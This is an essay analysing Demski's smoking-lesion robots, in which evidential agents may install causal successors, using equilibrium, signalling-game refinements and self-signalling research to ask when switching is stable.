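Universal switching would therefore make every smoke-lover that now abstains 10 points better off and leave the non-smoke-lovers no worse off. The non-smoke-lovers refuse because of a cigarette that none of their successors would smoke. The commenter and the respondent disagreed on this point. The commenter is right that a non-smoke-lover would lose nothing. But an equilibrium depends on what the robots expect when they choose, and a non-smoke-lover can't tell that it is one, so it expects to lose half a point.

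### Trusting a future self

The commenter's closing remark about an agent that doesn't trust its future self describes the non-smoke-lover well. The usual reason for such distrust is that a successor might have different goals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) poses this problem with Emmy, an agent who is part of the environment she acts on and so can alter herself. As she finds more ways to improve, she needs some assurance that she won't change her original goals in ways she would regret.

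Emmy wouldn't need to worry about an oracle successor's goals, since they are the same as those of the robot that installs it. The non-smoke-lover still distrusts it. The robot predicts the successor's behaviour with its epistemic module, which has no access to the robot's goals and assigns a probability of one half to smoking when switching carries no information. It then evaluates that behaviour with its decision module, which uses those goals and counts smoking as a waste. A robot that could combine the two modules would see that a successor sharing its goals wouldn't want to smoke.

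Staying evidential protects the non-smoke-lover from this imagined danger. Even if it were a smoke-lover, its later self would almost never smoke, because smoking would be such bad news. The non-smoke-lover therefore values the same reluctance to smoke that leaves each smoke-lover worse off by 10.

The guarantee depends on the robot sticking to its choice. In the game above, each robot chooses once. If it could choose again every day, staying evidential today would only leave the decision to tomorrow's robot, which would be just as ignorant of its type and might switch. With an exploration rate of one in a thousand, exploration alone would convert nearly a tenth of the robots within a hundred days. A non-smoke-lover would have to allow for the chance that it was a smoke-lover that would later switch and smoke, so it would have a reason to give up the power to rewrite itself while it could.

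## Why does the choice of a successor reveal a robot's own preferences to it?

A non-smoke-lover that distrusts the oracle successor could instead install a causal successor with a utility function that makes smoking worth −1, as the respondent suggested. That successor would never smoke, whichever type the robot was. But giving it that function would be evidence of the robot's own utility function, as would any choice of successor that the two types make differently.

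### How the information gets out

Smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers make the same forecasts about every program they could install, and differ only in the utility functions they use to rank the programs. If they tend to install different programs, their utility functions must be the reason. A robot that knows how each type chooses can therefore learn about its own utility function from its choice. One reader of *Smoking Lesion Steelman* called this "back-handed" information.

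An evidential robot takes this information into account before it chooses. If three quarters of the robots that install a program are smoke-lovers, the robot counts a 75% chance of destruction against that program.

Installing a program changes only the robot's beliefs about itself. A smoke-lover stays on the hunter's list even if the program overwrites its love of smoking.

A robot can write a utility function into a successor without knowing whether the function is its own, because it ranks successors by what they would do. If installing a successor revealed nothing, the values would be:

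| Causal successor | Smoke-lover | Non-smoke-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking written in as +10 (always smokes) | −40 | −51 |
| Utility oracle (smokes if the robot is a smoke-lover) | −45 | −50.5 |
| Smoking written in as −1 (never smokes) | −50 | −50 |

Each type of robot ranks the successor with its own function first, the oracle successor second, and the successor with the other type's function last. But if the robots act on these rankings, their choices reveal their types almost perfectly, and the values in the table no longer apply.

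### False utility functions

Suppose that only non-smoke-lovers write in −1, apart from a few smoke-lovers who do it while exploring. Writing in −1 is then almost conclusive evidence that a robot is not on the list, so this successor is worth about 0 to a non-smoke-lover. That is the best possible news for a non-smoke-lover, so the evidence makes switching more attractive, whereas the respondent thought it would probably cancel out any reason to switch.

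However, a smoke-lover also values the successor at about 0, because it doesn't know its type and would draw the same conclusion from installing it. If it wrote in its true function, it would conclude that it was almost certainly on the list, an outcome it values at about −90, so it writes in −1 instead.

The news gets worse as more smoke-lovers write in −1. Once half of them have done so, about a third of the robots with that successor are smoke-lovers, and the successor is worth about −33. That is still far better than −90, so the copying continues until smoke-lovers are about as common among these robots as in the whole population. The successor is then worth about −50, and a robot learns almost nothing about its own preferences by installing it.

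If every robot must write in one function or the other, the choice is the same as in the smoking game. In the population of two million, about 998,500 smoke-lovers write in −1 and 1,500 write in +10. If the robots can also stay evidential, only enough smoke-lovers write in −1 to match the number of non-smoke-lovers who do. For example, if 300,000 non-smoke-lovers write in −1, about 300,000 smoke-lovers do too.

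These smoke-lovers have given themselves a false utility function. Their successors follow CDT correctly but never smoke, because that function counts smoking as a waste. The hunter destroys the robots anyway, so they gain nothing by giving up smoking. A whole population could switch to CDT in this way and still average about −50, as it did under EDT. The mistake would also be hard to correct, because a successor would use the false function to judge any proposal to restore the true one, and would conclude that restoring it could only lead to pointless smoking.

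### No program for non-smoke-lovers alone

A cleverer program would not solve the problem. With Demski's payoffs and equal numbers of the two types, there is no equilibrium in which an appreciable number of non-smoke-lovers install a program that smoke-lovers install only when exploring.

Suppose there were such a program. Apart from the non-smoke-lovers that install it, most robots would be smoke-lovers. So at least one program that smoke-lovers choose deliberately must have at least as many smoke-lovers as non-smoke-lovers among its users. A robot that installs that program has at least a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so even if the program always smokes, it is worth at most 10 − 50 = −40 to a smoke-lover. The non-smoke-lovers' program is worth about 0, so the smoke-lovers would install it instead.

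The argument requires only that a robot installing the non-smoke-lovers' program has less than a 40% chance of being a smoke-lover. This holds whenever non-smoke-lovers install that program at more than 1.5 times the exploration rate. The argument doesn't depend on what the programs do or which decision theory they follow.

Similar reasoning limits how much any choice can reveal in equilibrium. Half of all the robots are smoke-lovers, so the users of at least one program must have at most a 50% chance of being smoke-lovers, and that program is worth at least −50 to a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover would not deliberately choose anything worse, and since it gets at most 10 from smoking, it would not choose a program that left it with more than a 60% chance. There is also a lower limit. As the proof showed, at least one program that smoke-lovers choose is worth −40 or less to them, so if another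 program left a robot with less than a 40% chance, all the smoke-lovers would move to it.

In equilibrium, then, a robot's choice can move its probability of being a smoke-lover at most ten percentage points away from one half. The robots would abandon choices that reveal much more.

### A rule for switching between functions

The respondent also wondered whether a robot could write a rule for switching between the utility oracle and a hand-written function. They doubted this would help, because a useful rule would again reveal too much about the robot's motives.

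The two functions would be the same, since a robot prefers to write in its own. A non-smoke-lover that writes in −1 will never smoke, whether its successor consults the oracle or the written function. The switch affects what the successor does only if the robot is a smoke-lover, and a non-smoke-lover cannot rule out that it is one.

Suppose the successor consults the oracle half the time and otherwise uses a written value of −1. If installing it reveals nothing about the robot's preferences, the robot expects it to smoke with probability one quarter. Installing it is then worth −47.5 to a smoke-lover and −50.25 to a non-smoke-lover, while not smoking is worth −50 to both. Smoke-lovers therefore install this successor slightly more often than non-smoke-lovers do, at about 1.11 times the exploration rate. If the successor always consulted the oracle, smoke-lovers would install it at 1.25 times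 the exploration rate.

A more complicated rule would run into the same difficulty. Let m be the probability that a program smokes, and P the probability that the robot is a smoke-lover, both given that the robot installs the program. Then the program's value is:

Smoke-lover: 10m − 100P

Non-smoke-lover: −m − 100P

The details of the rule affect these values only through m and P. Before counting any evidence, smoke-lovers want the highest possible m and non-smoke-lovers want the lowest. A rule that never leads to smoking doesn't help the smoke-lovers, but the two types disagree about whether to install one that sometimes does, so their choices reveal their type.

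### What the robot knows afterwards

A robot keeps the information its choice reveals. This adds to the commenter's worry about a robot not bound by its policy, because such a robot must predict what it will do after it has learned something about itself.

Suppose that 990,000 of the million non-smoke-lovers write in −1, while the smoke-lovers stay evidential and have not yet begun to copy them. A robot that stays evidential then has about a 99% chance of being a smoke-lover. Smoking can barely raise that chance, so the bad news it carries is no longer a deterrent. By the formula for populations with more than 90% smoke-lovers, about 91% of the smoke-lovers that stayed evidential would smoke.

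EDT keeps a robot from smoking only while the robot is unsure of its type, and choosing a successor can remove that uncertainty. So if a non-smoke-lover stays evidential because it expects its later self not to smoke, it has to consider what staying will reveal about its type. It might trust itself not to smoke now but doubt that the same program would refrain a day later, after learning the bad news about its type.

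A robot might adopt a policy that it is free to abandon, such as never smoking. But smoke-lovers could copy such a policy even more easily than a hand-written function, because they wouldn't have to give up smoking for good. The policy would therefore be weak evidence of a robot's type, and the robot would still use its true utility function to evaluate smoking again the next day.

### Signalling to others and to oneself

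Economists study similar mimicry in signalling games. *Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia entry, defines these as two-player games in which only one player is informed. That player sends a message that can depend on its type, and the other responds. In a separating equilibrium the types send different messages, and in a pooling equilibrium they all send the same one.

The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. In *Module 16*, a set of lecture notes, Georgiadis explains that able workers get more education so that employers can recognize them. The signal is credible because only able workers are willing to pay for it. A 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses a version in which education costs abler workers less. Suppose some workers produce 1 and others 2, and employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. If a unit of education costs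 the less able workers 1 and the abler workers one half, the abler workers can separate themselves by getting one unit. The others would have to spend their whole pay rise to copy them.

Not smoking does not reveal a robot's preferences, because smoke-lovers give up too little by copying non-smoke-lovers. A smoke-lover that writes −1 into its successor gives up a cigarette worth 10, but if only non-smoke-lovers did this, it would seem to save the robot from a loss of 100. Smoke-lovers would stop copying only if smoking were worth at least 100 to them.

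A penalty for impostors would not deter them either. Suppose the non-smoke-lovers' program also consulted the oracle and imposed a loss of 900 on any smoke-lover that had installed it. If only about one in a thousand of its users were smoke-lovers, a smoke-lover would assign probability 0.001 to losing 1,000 and value the program at −1. It would still copy the non-smoke-lovers, because installing the program would be evidence that the penalty didn't apply to it. Spence's workers already know how able they are, so their choices give them no such evidence.

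The most important difference from Spence's model is that the hunter doesn't respond to anything the robots do. In Spence's model, an employer sees the worker's education and pays a higher wage, so even a causal agent has a reason to send the signal. If the hunter had no list, and destroyed each robot with a chance equal to the probability that it was a smoke-lover, given its choice, causal robots would use the same formula as evidential ones and would rightly copy the non-smoke-lovers too.

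People also seem to send signals to themselves. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) describes an experiment that Quattrone and Tversky published in 1984. Subjects held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told them that exercise would change their tolerance in a way that revealed whether they had an inborn heart condition that shortens life. They told half the subjects that a bad heart would increase their tolerance, and the other half that it would decrease it. After a minute of exercise the subjects repeated the test, and for most of them tolerance changed in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Few were aware of trying to influence the result, and doing so could not have changed their hearts.

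Prelec and Bodner explain such behaviour with a division much like the one between the robots' two modules. The "gut" knows a person's disposition and influences the choice, but the conscious mind has to infer the disposition from what the person does. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, write the value of an action x as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

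V(x) = u(x) + λ × Σ v(θ) × p(θ | x)

Here u(x) is the person's satisfaction from the action itself, θ is a disposition the person might have, v(θ) is the pleasure or pain of discovering that disposition, and λ is the weight of such news. Demski's evidential robots use this formula with λ = 1 and with v equal to −100 for a smoke-lover and 0 for a non-smoke-lover.

The model also includes the discounting that makes the hand-written function worthless as evidence of the robot's preferences. Prelec and Bodner give the example of someone who takes their own 25-cent donation as proof of generosity. Correctly interpreted, the gift proves very little, because the wish to feel generous would be reason enough to give a quarter. Similarly, writing in −1 proves very little once smoke-lovers do it to get the good news.

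People may keep up a pretence even when it no longer convinces them. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student with nothing to show for about six years of work who announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend said she never would, the student threw a glass of sherry at him. She may have believed her claim, but their model also allows that she knew it was false and felt compelled to make it anyway. A smoke-lover that writes in −1 after nearly all the others have done so resembles the student in the second case. Writing in the false function gives it no good news, because its probability of being a smoke-lover stays at 50%, but writing in the true one would raise that probability to 60%.

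Self-signalling can still be worthwhile for a person because good news about oneself is pleasant. The action causes that pleasure, so a causal agent could reasonably count it as a benefit. The robots can't benefit in this way, because they get no pleasure from good news and the news doesn't make them any safer.

The robots are also unusual in drawing correct conclusions from what they do. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2024) studies a person who remembers his actions but not all the reasons for them, and who stubbornly thinks his motives are better than they are. For instance, a smoker who underestimates his own impatience may conclude that smoking helps him concentrate, and then smoke even more. His beliefs settle in a "self-observation equilibrium", where they best explain the behaviour they produce. He acts on his true motives but is wrong about what they are,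 whereas a smoke-lover that copies the non-smoke-lovers is right to put its chance of being a smoke-lover at one half, but hands its later choices to a program with the wrong motives.

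## Which outcomes are stable, and on which assumptions do they depend?

When a robot can only stay evidential or install an oracle successor, nearly every robot stays. The commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* attributed outcomes like this one to a "degenerate" feature of the example, which is that non-smoke-lovers gain exactly nothing by leaving EDT. If that is the cause, giving non-smoke-lovers a reason to leave should remove the bad outcome.

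We can test this by keeping the two options and changing one assumption at a time. As before, x is the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it switches, and y is the probability given that it stays. The examples use a million robots of each type and an exploration rate of one in a thousand.

### A free cigarette

Non-smoke-lovers prefer staying over universal switching by 0.5, which is the cost of a cigarette (1) multiplied by the smoke-lovers' share of the population (0.5). Lowering the cost weakens this preference, but universal switching fails as long as the cost is above zero. At a cost of 0.001, a non-smoke-lover still prefers staying by 0.0005, and no advantage of switching outweighs that.

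If switching loses an agent no utility at all, the objection no longer applies and universal switching is an equilibrium, as the commenter supposed. This assumes that a causal successor with nothing to gain from smoking doesn't smoke. The equilibrium is weak, because non-smoke-lovers don't prefer switching to staying evidential, and if a few of them begin to stay, they have no incentive to go back to switching.

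The table shows what happens as they drift. Each pair of values gives switching first and staying second.

| Non-smoke-lovers that stay | Smoke-lovers that stay | Non-smoke-lover: switch, stay | Smoke-lover: switch, stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −50.0, −50.0 | −45.0, −50.0 |
| 1,010 | 1,000 | −50.0, −49.8 | −45.0, −49.8 |
| 1,220 | 1,000 | −50.0, −45.0 | −45.0, −45.0 |
| 500,000 | about 447,700 | −52.5, −47.2 | −47.2, −47.2 |
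| 999,000 | about 998,750 | −55.6, −50.0 | −50.0, −50.0 |

In the first row, the only robots that stay evidential are explorers. If ten more non-smoke-lovers stay, staying becomes slightly good news, because a robot that stays is then a little less likely to be a smoke-lover. This gives the other non-smoke-lovers a reason to stay, and the news improves as they do. Once about 220 extra have stayed, the news is good enough that smoke-lovers start to stay too. They join only until they are indifferent, but non-smoke-lovers still strictly prefer staying at that point, so the number that stay keeps growing until nearly every robot is evidential again.

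Non-smoke-lovers start out staying as rarely as exploration allows, so the drift can only make them stay more often and can't cancel out. It could also be much faster than in the table, because if two options are exactly tied, even the smallest unbiased errors in the robots' calculations immediately make half the non-smoke-lovers stay.

The last row has the same equilibrium as Demski's original payoffs, in which smoke-lovers switch at 1.25 times the exploration rate. A smoke-lover's calculation doesn't include the utility a non-smoke-lover loses by smoking, so changing that loss doesn't affect the switching rate.

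### If both types enjoy smoking

If smoking has zero utility for non-smoke-lovers, they have no incentive to adopt CDT. Now suppose they enjoy it a little, at +1, while smoke-lovers still enjoy it at +10, and the hunter still destroys only the robots on his list. An oracle successor then smokes in either type of robot, and both types can gain from adopting CDT.

If every robot switches, switching is worth −40 to a smoke-lover and −49 to a non-smoke-lover. Staying is worth −50 to both, as long as evidential robots still hardly ever smoke. Both types then strictly prefer to switch, so universal switching is now an equilibrium, as the commenter would have predicted.

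But the bad outcome also remains stable. If almost no robots switch, smoke-lovers do so at 1.5 times the exploration rate, so a robot that switches has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover. A non-smoke-lover then values switching at 1 − 60 = −59 and stays. Even if its enjoyment of smoking were worth +9.9, switching would be worth −50.1, which is still worse than staying. Non-smoke-lovers stop preferring to stay only when they enjoy smoking as much as smoke-lovers do.

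(Another outcome also becomes possible. Since both types enjoy smoking, evidential robots could all smoke without revealing anything about themselves. They would then behave like causal robots already, and switching would make no difference.)

So the commenter was right that zero is a special case, because it separates payoffs that make universal switching impossible from payoffs that make it an equilibrium. But nearly universal staying is an equilibrium on both sides of zero, so zero can't be the cause. That equilibrium exists because smoke-lovers are more eager to switch than non-smoke-lovers, which makes a rare switch a bad sign.

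### Paying the robots to switch

Another way to give both types an incentive is to restore Demski's payoffs and add a reward r for switching, perhaps because the causal program uses fewer resources. Switching is then worth r − 90x to a smoke-lover and r − 101x to a non-smoke-lover.

When all the robots switch, any reward above 0.5 outweighs the non-smoke-lovers' objection. But if hardly any do, smoke-lovers switch just often enough to cancel the reward:

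r − 90x = −50, so x = (50 + r) / 90

A reward of 10 for switching raises x from 5/9 to 2/3, and smoke-lovers then switch at twice the exploration rate instead of 1.25 times. Because a few more smoke-lovers switch, switching becomes worse news for everyone. Non-smoke-lovers value it at 10 − 67.3 = −57.3, slightly less than the −56.1 they gave it without the reward.

This continues until the reward reaches 40. Switching is then worth 40 − 90 = −50 to a smoke-lover even if it proves that the robot is on the list, so the prospect of learning this can no longer deter smoke-lovers from switching.

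For any reward between 0.5 and 40, the robots face a coordination problem. With a reward of 10, if every robot switches, smoke-lovers get −80 and non-smoke-lovers get +10. If nearly all robots stay, most smoke-lovers get −100 and most non-smoke-lovers get 0. Both types do better when everyone switches, but a robot that expects the others to stay will stay too.

A larger reward also makes universal switching harder to upset:

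| Reward | Smoke-lovers that switch when nearly everyone stays | Extra non-smoke-lovers whose staying would upset universal switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,300 | about 20 |
| 10 | about 2,000 | about 470 |
| 20 | about 3,500 | about 1,300 |
| 30 | about 7,800 | about 2,900 |

These numbers are small in a population of two million, but explorers are so rare that a few hundred additional robots can change what an unusual choice indicates. The other equilibrium is similarly sensitive. With a reward of 10, if about 370 more non-smoke-lovers than usual switched by mistake, the remaining non-smoke-lovers would want to switch too, at least until more smoke-lovers switched and made switching bad news again.

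Rewards above 40 still don't guarantee universal switching. At a reward of 50, there is an equilibrium in which a third of the smoke-lovers switch and the non-smoke-lovers stay. A robot that stays then has a 40% chance of being a smoke-lover, so staying has an expected value of −40, the same as switching for a smoke-lover (50 − 90). At rewards between 90 and 101, all the smoke-lovers can switch while the non-smoke-lovers stay, so the choice reveals each robot's type almost perfectly. Universal switching is the only equilibrium once the reward exceeds 101, which is more than the robots lose by being destroyed.

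### Beliefs about the robots that stay

With no reward, universal switching falls short of stability by only half a point. It would be stable if robots that stay were thought slightly more likely to be smoke-lovers. A non-smoke-lover will switch if staying is worth no more than −50.5, which requires a robot that stays to have at least a 50.5% chance of being a smoke-lover. Exploration produces that probability if smoke-lovers stay by accident about 2% more often than non-smoke-lovers do, or about 1,020 times for every 1,000.

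Demski's assumption of equal exploration rates therefore matters a good deal, and nothing in his story would make them differ by 2% in either direction. If they did differ in the right direction, both outcomes would be equilibria, because the one in which nearly all agents stay doesn't depend on a gap that small.

A gap in the other direction seems more likely if the robots' mistakes depend at all on their preferences. Suppose smoke-lovers explore 8% more often, so that a robot that stays has a 52% chance of being one. Non-smoke-lovers then prefer switching by 1.5 points, and smoke-lovers prefer it by 7. If errors in the robots' calculations have a standard deviation of half a point, about 1,350 in a million non-smoke-lovers will stay by mistake, and almost no smoke-lovers will. The chance that a robot that stays is a smoke-lover then falls from 52% to about 32%, and universal switching is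 no longer stable. Much smaller errors would leave it stable.

Work on signalling games also suggests that the gap would go the wrong way. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) studies players who try unusual signals to learn how others respond. In one example, a player is equally likely to be a high type or a low type, and can stay out for a payoff of 0 or go in. Going in is worth 2 or −2 to the high type, depending on the response, and 1 or −3 to the low type. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because the other player would assume that anyone who went in was probably the low type.

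But the high type always gets 1 more from going in, so it keeps experimenting for at least as long as the low type does. If players care enough about the future, the other player eventually learns that going in isn't a sign of the low type, and the equilibrium breaks down. With one set of starting beliefs, this happens when players value a payoff next period at 92% or more of a payoff now. If players care only about the present, they never experiment, so the equilibrium lasts.

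Non-smoke-lovers resemble the high type because staying always compares more favorably with switching for them than for smoke-lovers. If the robots explored for similar reasons, non-smoke-lovers would try staying more often. The comparison is loose, though, because Demski's robots already know everything about the situation except their own types, and they explore because he stipulates that they do.

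Without that stipulation, agents might never see evidence against a mistaken belief. The follow-up paper *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) includes a game in which senders who know the receivers' payoffs never try a certain signal, so the receivers' beliefs about that signal depend entirely on what they believed at the start. Similarly, robots that never explored could all switch because they believed that only smoke-lovers stay, and no robot would stay to provide evidence against that belief.

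### Which type would be more eager to stay?

Economists use rules called refinements to decide which of these untested beliefs are reasonable, which reduces the number of equilibria. *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) proposed a refinement called divinity. As *Signaling Games* defines it, an unexpected choice must count as stronger evidence for the types that gain more by making it. A stricter refinement, D1, attributes the choice entirely to the types with the most to gain.

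To apply them to the robots, suppose that there is no exploration and every robot switches. A non-smoke-lover would want to stay if y were below 50.5%, but a smoke-lover would want to only if y were below 45%. Non-smoke-lovers would therefore want to stay under every belief that would make smoke-lovers want to, and under some others as well. Under D1, a robot that stays must then be taken to be a non-smoke-lover. That makes staying worth 0, so every robot wants to stay and universal switching fails.

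Divinity is less strict and allows y to be up to 50%, the smoke-lovers' share of the population. But universal switching needs a y of 50.5%, so it fails under divinity too, by the same half a percentage point as before.

This outcome would survive a weaker rule, the Intuitive Criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps also published in 1987. It excludes a type only if that type could not gain from a choice, whatever anyone inferred from it. Robots of either type would gain by staying if staying proved that a robot was a non-smoke-lover, so the criterion excludes neither.

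D1 removes the outcome that is better for the robots but keeps the worse one, in which no robot switches. Here a smoke-lover would want to switch if x were below about 55.6%, and a non-smoke-lover only if x were below about 49.5%. Because the smoke-lover would switch over a wider range of x, D1 implies that any robot that switches is a smoke-lover. Switching is then worth −90 to a smoke-lover and −101 to a non-smoke-lover, so neither switches.

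The choice of refinement matters more when there is a reward. Universal switching can be stable under divinity once the reward reaches 0.5, but under D1 only once it reaches 50.5. Equal exploration gives the same threshold as divinity, because half of accidental stayers are then smoke-lovers.

How much weight the refinements deserve is open to dispute. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains that Cho and Kreps imagined a player giving a speech to explain an unexpected move. Critics replied that if players can give such speeches, the game should include them. That objection has less force here because a robot has no audience. Its epistemic module only has to explain why the robot stayed, and can use the fact that non-smoke-lovers find staying more attractive. But if the robot stayed by accident, its preferences had nothing to do with the choice, and using D1 would mean inferring too much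 from it.

Banks and Sobel also show that an equilibrium that fails divinity cannot belong to a stable component, which is a set of equilibria that survives small mistakes by the players. Their theorem concerns games with a separate receiver, but the robots' case is consistent with it, since universal switching survives mistakes that smoke-lovers make more often and fails when both types make them equally often.

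The table gives the results for equal numbers of the two types. The robots explore in every row except the last. "Nearly everyone stays" means that only explorers and a few extra smoke-lovers switch.

| Assumption | Surviving equilibria | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's payoffs | Nearly everyone stays | Stable |
| Smoking costs non-smoke-lovers nothing | Everyone switches; nearly everyone stays | Universal switching unravels if any non-smoke-lovers drift; staying is stable |
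| Both types enjoy smoking, smoke-lovers more (evidential robots hardly smoke) | Everyone switches; nearly everyone stays | Both survive small errors |
| Reward between 0.5 and 40 | Everyone switches; nearly everyone stays | Both survive small errors, but a few hundred robots can upset universal switching when the reward is 10 |
| Reward between 40 and 101 | Everyone switches; some or all smoke-lovers switch and non-smoke-lovers stay | Both survive small errors |
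| Reward above 101 | Everyone switches | Stable |
| Smoke-lovers stay by accident over 2% more often | Everyone switches; nearly everyone stays | Universal switching lasts only while the gap does; staying is stable |
| No exploration, and D1 governs beliefs | Everyone stays | Stable, because switching would mark a robot as a smoke-lover |

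## Would the robots switch if they valued successors differently?

Changing the payoffs or the exploration rates doesn't affect the rule a robot uses to score worlds in which it would be the other type. When everyone else installs an oracle successor, that rule is a non-smoke-lover's only reason to refuse one. In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein argued that the rule is the problem.

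### Treutlein's diagnosis

Demski thought EDT fails the robots because they can't condition on their own utility functions. Treutlein doubted this. An agent that can't condition on a fact has to choose without it, and he didn't think that was a problem in itself. (He also thought this kind of ignorance could be turned into a counterexample to CDT.) He objected instead to the way the robots combine probabilities with utilities.

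A smoke-lover is unsure of its own type, so it assigns some probability to being a non-smoke-lover. But it then scores that possibility with a smoke-lover's +10. Treutlein writes that the robots "fail to condition two factors of the same product on the same knowledge".

His alternative scores each world with the utility function the robot would have in it:

E[U | a] = P(S₁ | a) × E[U₁ | S₁, a] + P(S₂ | a) × E[U₂ | S₂, a]

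Here a is an act, S₁ is the possibility that the robot is a smoke-lover, S₂ is the possibility that it is a non-smoke-lover, and U₁ and U₂ are the two types' utility functions. This rule, which can be called type-matched valuation, uses only the four payoffs that robots can actually receive: −90 and −100 for smoke-lovers, and −1 and 0 for non-smoke-lovers.

### Everybody smokes

Let P be the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given its act. Under type-matched valuation, the two acts are worth:

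Smoking: −90P − (1 − P)

Not smoking: −100P

These values are the same for both types. The types also have the same beliefs, so they make the same choice except when exploring, and a robot's choice is no evidence of its type. P is therefore one half for both acts. Smoking is worth −45.5 and not smoking is worth −50, so every robot smokes. Causal robots that used type-matched valuation would get the same two numbers. As Treutlein pointed out, no Newcomb-like problem arises.

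Smoke-lovers now get −90 instead of about −100. But non-smoke-lovers get −1 instead of 0, because they pay for cigarettes they don't enjoy. The average is −45.5, compared with about −50 for Demski's evidential robots and −45 for his causal ones.

Non-smoke-lovers make this mistake whenever smoke-lovers are more than 1/11 of the population. If n is the share of smoke-lovers, smoking is worth −1 − 89n and not smoking is worth −100n, and these are equal at n = 1/11. If a tenth of the robots are smoke-lovers, smoking is worth −9.9 and not smoking is worth −10, so all the robots smoke, though nine tenths of them get no benefit from it. Below 1/11, none of them smoke, and the smoke-lovers miss out on the benefit they would have had.

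### Everybody switches

A robot can avoid both mistakes by installing a successor that knows its type. With equal numbers of the two types, and if the choice reveals nothing, the possible successors have these values for every robot:

| Successor | Value |
|---|---|
| Oracle successor (smokes only if the robot is a smoke-lover) | −45 |
| Always smokes | −45.5 |
| Never smokes | −50 |
| Smokes only if the robot is a non-smoke-lover | −50.5 |

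Under own-utility valuation, a smoke-lover gave the first and last of these successors the same value, because it didn't matter whether the smoking happened in the world where the robot would enjoy it. Under type-matched valuation, their values differ by 5.5.

A robot of either type that stays evidential will later smoke, so staying is worth −45.5. Both types therefore prefer the oracle successor by half a point. Non-smoke-lovers previously rejected it by the same margin because they counted the loss from smoking a cigarette in the world where they were smoke-lovers. Now they count avoiding that loss in the world where they aren't.

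The commenter's original claim, that both types would turn themselves into causal agents, is therefore true of robots that use Treutlein's formula. This outcome is also the only equilibrium if the two types break ties in the same way. Both types assign the same value to every option, so they choose alike. If their exploration rates are also equal, no option is evidence of a robot's type, and the oracle successor has the highest value. Another equilibrium would require the types to behave differently when two options are exactly tied. For example, if 50.3% of smoke-lovers and 49.7% of non-smoke-lovers switched, switching and staying would be about equally good, but nothing in the robots' calculations would produce that difference.

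Small errors can no longer disrupt universal switching, because they affect both types equally, but unequal exploration still could. If non-smoke-lovers accidentally stayed about 2.3% more often than smoke-lovers, staying would be good enough news to outweigh the half-point advantage of switching.

Changing the mix of types has no such effect. When the choice reveals nothing, the oracle successor beats the one that always smokes by 1 − n and the one that never smokes by 10n, so it is best for any mix of the two types.

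The robots gain from this switch because the successor acts on their true preferences. A causal formula alone wouldn't achieve that. A causal successor that used type-matched valuation without consulting the oracle would smoke in either type of robot and be worth −45.5, the same as not switching. Demski's original causal robot would be as good as the oracle successor. It applies its own utility function in every world, a practice Treutlein criticised, but under CDT this leads each type to the act it prefers.

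### The designer's point of view

A designer who wanted the robots to do as well as possible by their own standards, and had to choose one program for all of them before anyone decided which would be smoke-lovers, would rank the programs the same way. Half the robots will be smoke-lovers, so she expects an average of −45 from the oracle successor, −45.5 from a program that always smokes, and −50 from one that never does.

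Demski wrote that an updateless agent could not retreat to a more ignorant position, "at least not one which would be helpful". He was right about the robots' beliefs, since a robot never knows its type. But a robot's decision module contains a utility function from the start. The designer chooses before that function is fixed, so she is in a more ignorant position than any robot in this respect, and that position is helpful.

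Still, this doesn't refute Demski's claim as he meant it. His updateless agent chooses its policy only once it exists, and by then a robot already has its preferences. To reason as the designer does, a non-smoke-lover would have to set its own utility function aside and give weight to what it would want as a smoke-lover, which it has no reason to do under own-utility valuation.

The designer's ranking also depends partly on how she compares the two types' utilities, which have no natural common unit. If she counted each unit of a non-smoke-lover's utility more than ten times as heavily as a smoke-lover's, she would rather have no robots smoke than have them all smoke. Robots that used the same weights in the smoking game would all refrain. But she would still rank the oracle successor first, because it lets each type do what that type likes best, so the case for switching is more secure than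 the case for smoking.

### A robot that chooses causally

Suppose instead that the robots keep own-utility valuation but choose their successors by the causal formula. Each robot keeps its probability of being a smoke-lover at one half whatever it installs, so it values each successor as an evidential robot would if installing that successor revealed nothing about whether the robot is a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover ranks a written +10 first (−40), the oracle second (−45) and a written −1 last (−50). A non-smoke-lover ranks the written −1 first (−50), the oracle second (−50.5) and the written +10 last (−51).

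Only the evidential robots abandon these rankings once the types begin to choose differently. Each robot writes in its own type's function, which reveals its type almost perfectly, but neither type has a reason to copy the other.

No robot ranks the oracle first, because a smoke-lover would prefer a successor that is certain to smoke, and a non-smoke-lover would prefer one that is certain not to. The result is still the same as if they had all installed the oracle, because smoke-lovers smoke and non-smoke-lovers don't.

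This gives four combinations, with the robots' average payoffs:

| How the robot chooses | Own-utility valuation | Type-matched valuation |
|---|---|---|
| By the evidential formula | Hardly any robots smoke; about −50 | All install the oracle; −45 |
| By the causal formula | Each type writes in its own function; −45 | All install the oracle; −45 |

Only the combination of formula and valuation in Demski's example loses the five points. Demski would change the formula, and Treutlein would change the valuation. Either change is enough to avoid the loss, so we can't tell from the payoffs which of them identified the real error.

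### Is own-utility valuation a mistake?

In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein study agents who are unsure of their own beliefs, preferences or options. In their account of standard decision theory, an agent applies her actual utility function to every world she thinks possible, including worlds where she has a different one. They mention in a footnote that a theory might use a mixture of utility functions instead, but set the idea aside.

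The standard rule is often sensible. Someone who hates cruelty thinks it would be harmful even in a world where she enjoyed it, because she judges that world by the values she has now. She would be right to refuse a drug that made her cruel and happy.

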